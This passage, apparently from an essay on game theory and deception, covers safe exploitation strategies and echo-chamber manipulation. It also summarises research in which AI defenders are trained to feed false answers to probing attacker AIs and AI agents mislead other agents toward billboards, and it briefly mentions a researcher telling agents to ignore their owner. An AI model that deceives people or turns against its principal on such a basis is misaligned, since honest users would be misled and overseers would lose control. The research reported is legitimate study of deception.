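|---|---|---|
| Target plays heads | 1 | −1 |
| Target plays tails | −5 (target believes −1) | 1 |

The target still tosses a fair coin and thinks it can't lose on average. The opponent always plays heads, and the target loses an average of 2 per round. If it had known the payoffs, it would have refused to play, or played heads three times in four, which limits the average loss to 0.5. Maximin protects a target from false beliefs about what its opponent will do, but not from false beliefs about the game. Artemov and Prud'homme showed that an opponent can sometimes steer a target with truthful commitments even when the target knows its own payoffs.

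Seeming unpredictable can also serve as a threat. President Nixon told an aide that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. He called this the Madman Theory and predicted that their leader would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. The two sides didn't sign a peace agreement until 1973. Unlike tossing a coin in matching pennies, this strategy works only if the opponent believes the act and gives in.

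### Using a forecast without relying on it completely

Tossing a fair coin in matching pennies earns nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays heads. A target with a forecast of its opponent's behaviour may want to use it while limiting the damage if the forecast is wrong. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, analyse a simple compromise in which the target follows the forecast with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin.

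Suppose the forecast is that the opponent will always play heads. The target wins λ on average if the forecast is right, and loses λ on average if the opponent always plays tails instead. In either case, it could have won 1 by playing the same side as the opponent.

| λ | Payoff if the forecast is right | Payoff if it is completely wrong | Missed opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
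| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns compare the target's payoff with the best it could have earned, first when the forecast is right and then when it is as wrong as possible. The two values always add up to 2. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy in this game can do better, since any strategy with a first value of at most 1 − λ has a second value of at least 1 + λ.

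A target that knew the forecast was right with probability q, and completely wrong otherwise, would have no reason to compromise. It would earn λ(2q − 1) on average, so it should follow the forecast completely if q is above 1/2 and ignore it if below. The compromise makes sense when the target can't trust its estimate of q, perhaps because the opponent has been behaving predictably to set a trap.

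*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) compares other ways of doing this. Restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the forecast with probability w and otherwise plays as well as it can. In matching pennies, the target then tosses a coin if w is below 1/2 and always acts on the forecast if w is above 1/2, so an overconfident target could lose 1 per round. Another method picks the strategy that does best against the forecast among those whose worst possible payoff is at most r below the maximin value. With r at 0.2, the target would play the forecast side 60 per cent of the time and could lose at most 0.2 per round on average.

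Damer and Gini combine the two methods for games in which the players have some interests in common. In these games, an opponent who only wants to do well for itself may be much less dangerous than one who wants to hurt the target, so they use w against the first kind and r against the second. The limit r doesn't always help. If the opponent has a move that hurts the target equally whatever the target does, every strategy has the same worst case, so the limit excludes none of them and the target might follow a bad forecast completely.

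They also describe a method that risks only what the target has already won. The target plays an equilibrium strategy until the opponent makes a mistake that raises the target's expected payoff. The target can then risk up to that amount trying to exploit the opponent. If the mistake was bait, the opponent can expect to win back no more than it gave up. The method can't be used in matching pennies, because flipping a fair coin has an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, which leaves the target no winnings to risk. It is more useful in games like poker, where a weak player can lose to someone who only plays an equilibrium strategy.

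### Misleading the opponent in return

A target can also guard its information by giving false answers to anyone trying to extract it. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to do this. In their test, a defender knows something private, such as an employee's division, department and team. An attacker, played by another AI system, may already know part of this and asks questions to learn the rest. The defender succeeds only if the attacker ends the conversation confident in a false answer and has learned nothing new that is true. The researchers used 225 scenarios for training and 75 for testing.

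In the hard scenarios, the attacker already knew something and could catch the defender in a lie. All the defenders below used the Qwen3-14B language model, except one that used Gemini 3 Pro.

| Defender | Attackers fooled in hard scenarios |
|---|---|
| Refuses sensitive questions | 0.3% |
| Gives wrong answers without considering what the attacker knows | 4% |
| Has instructions to work out what the attacker believes | 13% |
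| Gemini 3 Pro with the same instructions | 34% |
| Trained only to work out what the attacker already knows | 41% |
| Trained to do that and to fool the attacker | 42% |

Training a defender only to model the attacker helped it fool the attacker almost as much as training it both to model and to fool the attacker. This fits the earlier finding that deeper models of an opponent help a deceiver, though here the deceiver is guarding the information. Stronger attackers were harder to fool. The defender with both kinds of training fooled 31 per cent of attackers that asked the same thing in several ways, and 34 per cent of those that pretended to know more than they did.

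This test may make refusal look worse than it is in practice, because it gives no credit for keeping a secret without fooling anyone. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker who notices a refusal may come back with a stronger method. But they assume that everyone who asks is hostile. A defender that couldn't tell hostile people from honest ones would give false answers to both, and the honest people would then have to guard against its deception.

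### Refusing to deal, and learning whom to distrust

The simplest defence is to ignore a source entirely. If G is 1 and L is 20, ignoring a source that is honest 90 per cent of the time saves 1.1 per message on average, but ignoring one that is honest 99 per cent of the time gives up 0.79.

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well general suspicion works. The researchers simulated a simplified New York City in which 150 AI agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to lure them past advertising billboards. Agents gave each other directions without knowing which side the other was on. The researchers repeatedly trained both sides on the results of earlier rounds.

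| | Before training | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers that reached their destination | 46% | 45% | 57% |
| Travellers that visited a billboard | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| Bad advice not followed | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Honest advice not followed | 88% | 83% | 84% |

Before training, the travellers ignored almost all advice, whether bad or honest, and three quarters of them still ended up at a billboard. Training made them slightly more willing to follow honest advice. Round 8 had the fewest billboard visits and round 10 had the most successful journeys, so no version was best at both goals.

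Persistence seems to have helped the deceivers. Of the travellers that rejected the first bad suggestion, 85 per cent later gave in. Among those that met only one deceiver, 57 per cent visited a billboard, compared with 95 per cent of those that met several. Some of this difference may arise because travellers that wandered longer had more chances both to meet deceivers and to pass a billboard. The simulation also counted visits by travellers that had found their own way to a billboard. Sinha and colleagues used only small models from one family, so stronger agents might do better.

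A manipulator can also exploit suspicion. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear from outsiders, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust them. Hearing from outsiders can break up a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

A leader can persuade a follower to treat criticism of him as evidence that he is honest. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is honest, and he tells her that outsiders attack honest leaders 90 per cent of the time and dishonest ones only 30 per cent of the time. If she believes this, then by Bayes's rule the next attack raises her trust in him to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75 per cent. If outsiders would in fact attack him equally often whether or not he was honest, her trust should have stayed at 50 per cent.

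The listening rule doesn't protect the follower, because a deceiver can distort h, her belief about how often outsiders are honest. If the leader convinces her that they are honest 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 99, she will ignore them whenever believing a lie would lose her 20, and will lose 0.79 on average each time. The researcher who told Doug and Mira to ignore their owner was trying something similar.

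She can still test outsiders on matters where a lie would do her little harm. When G and L are both 1, she should act on a message even if she thinks outsiders are honest only 60 per cent of the time, and she can then see whether it was true. If she cuts off all contact, she never gets this evidence about their honesty. A manipulator therefore has a reason to exaggerate L as well, for example by telling followers that even a single conversation with an outsider is dangerous.
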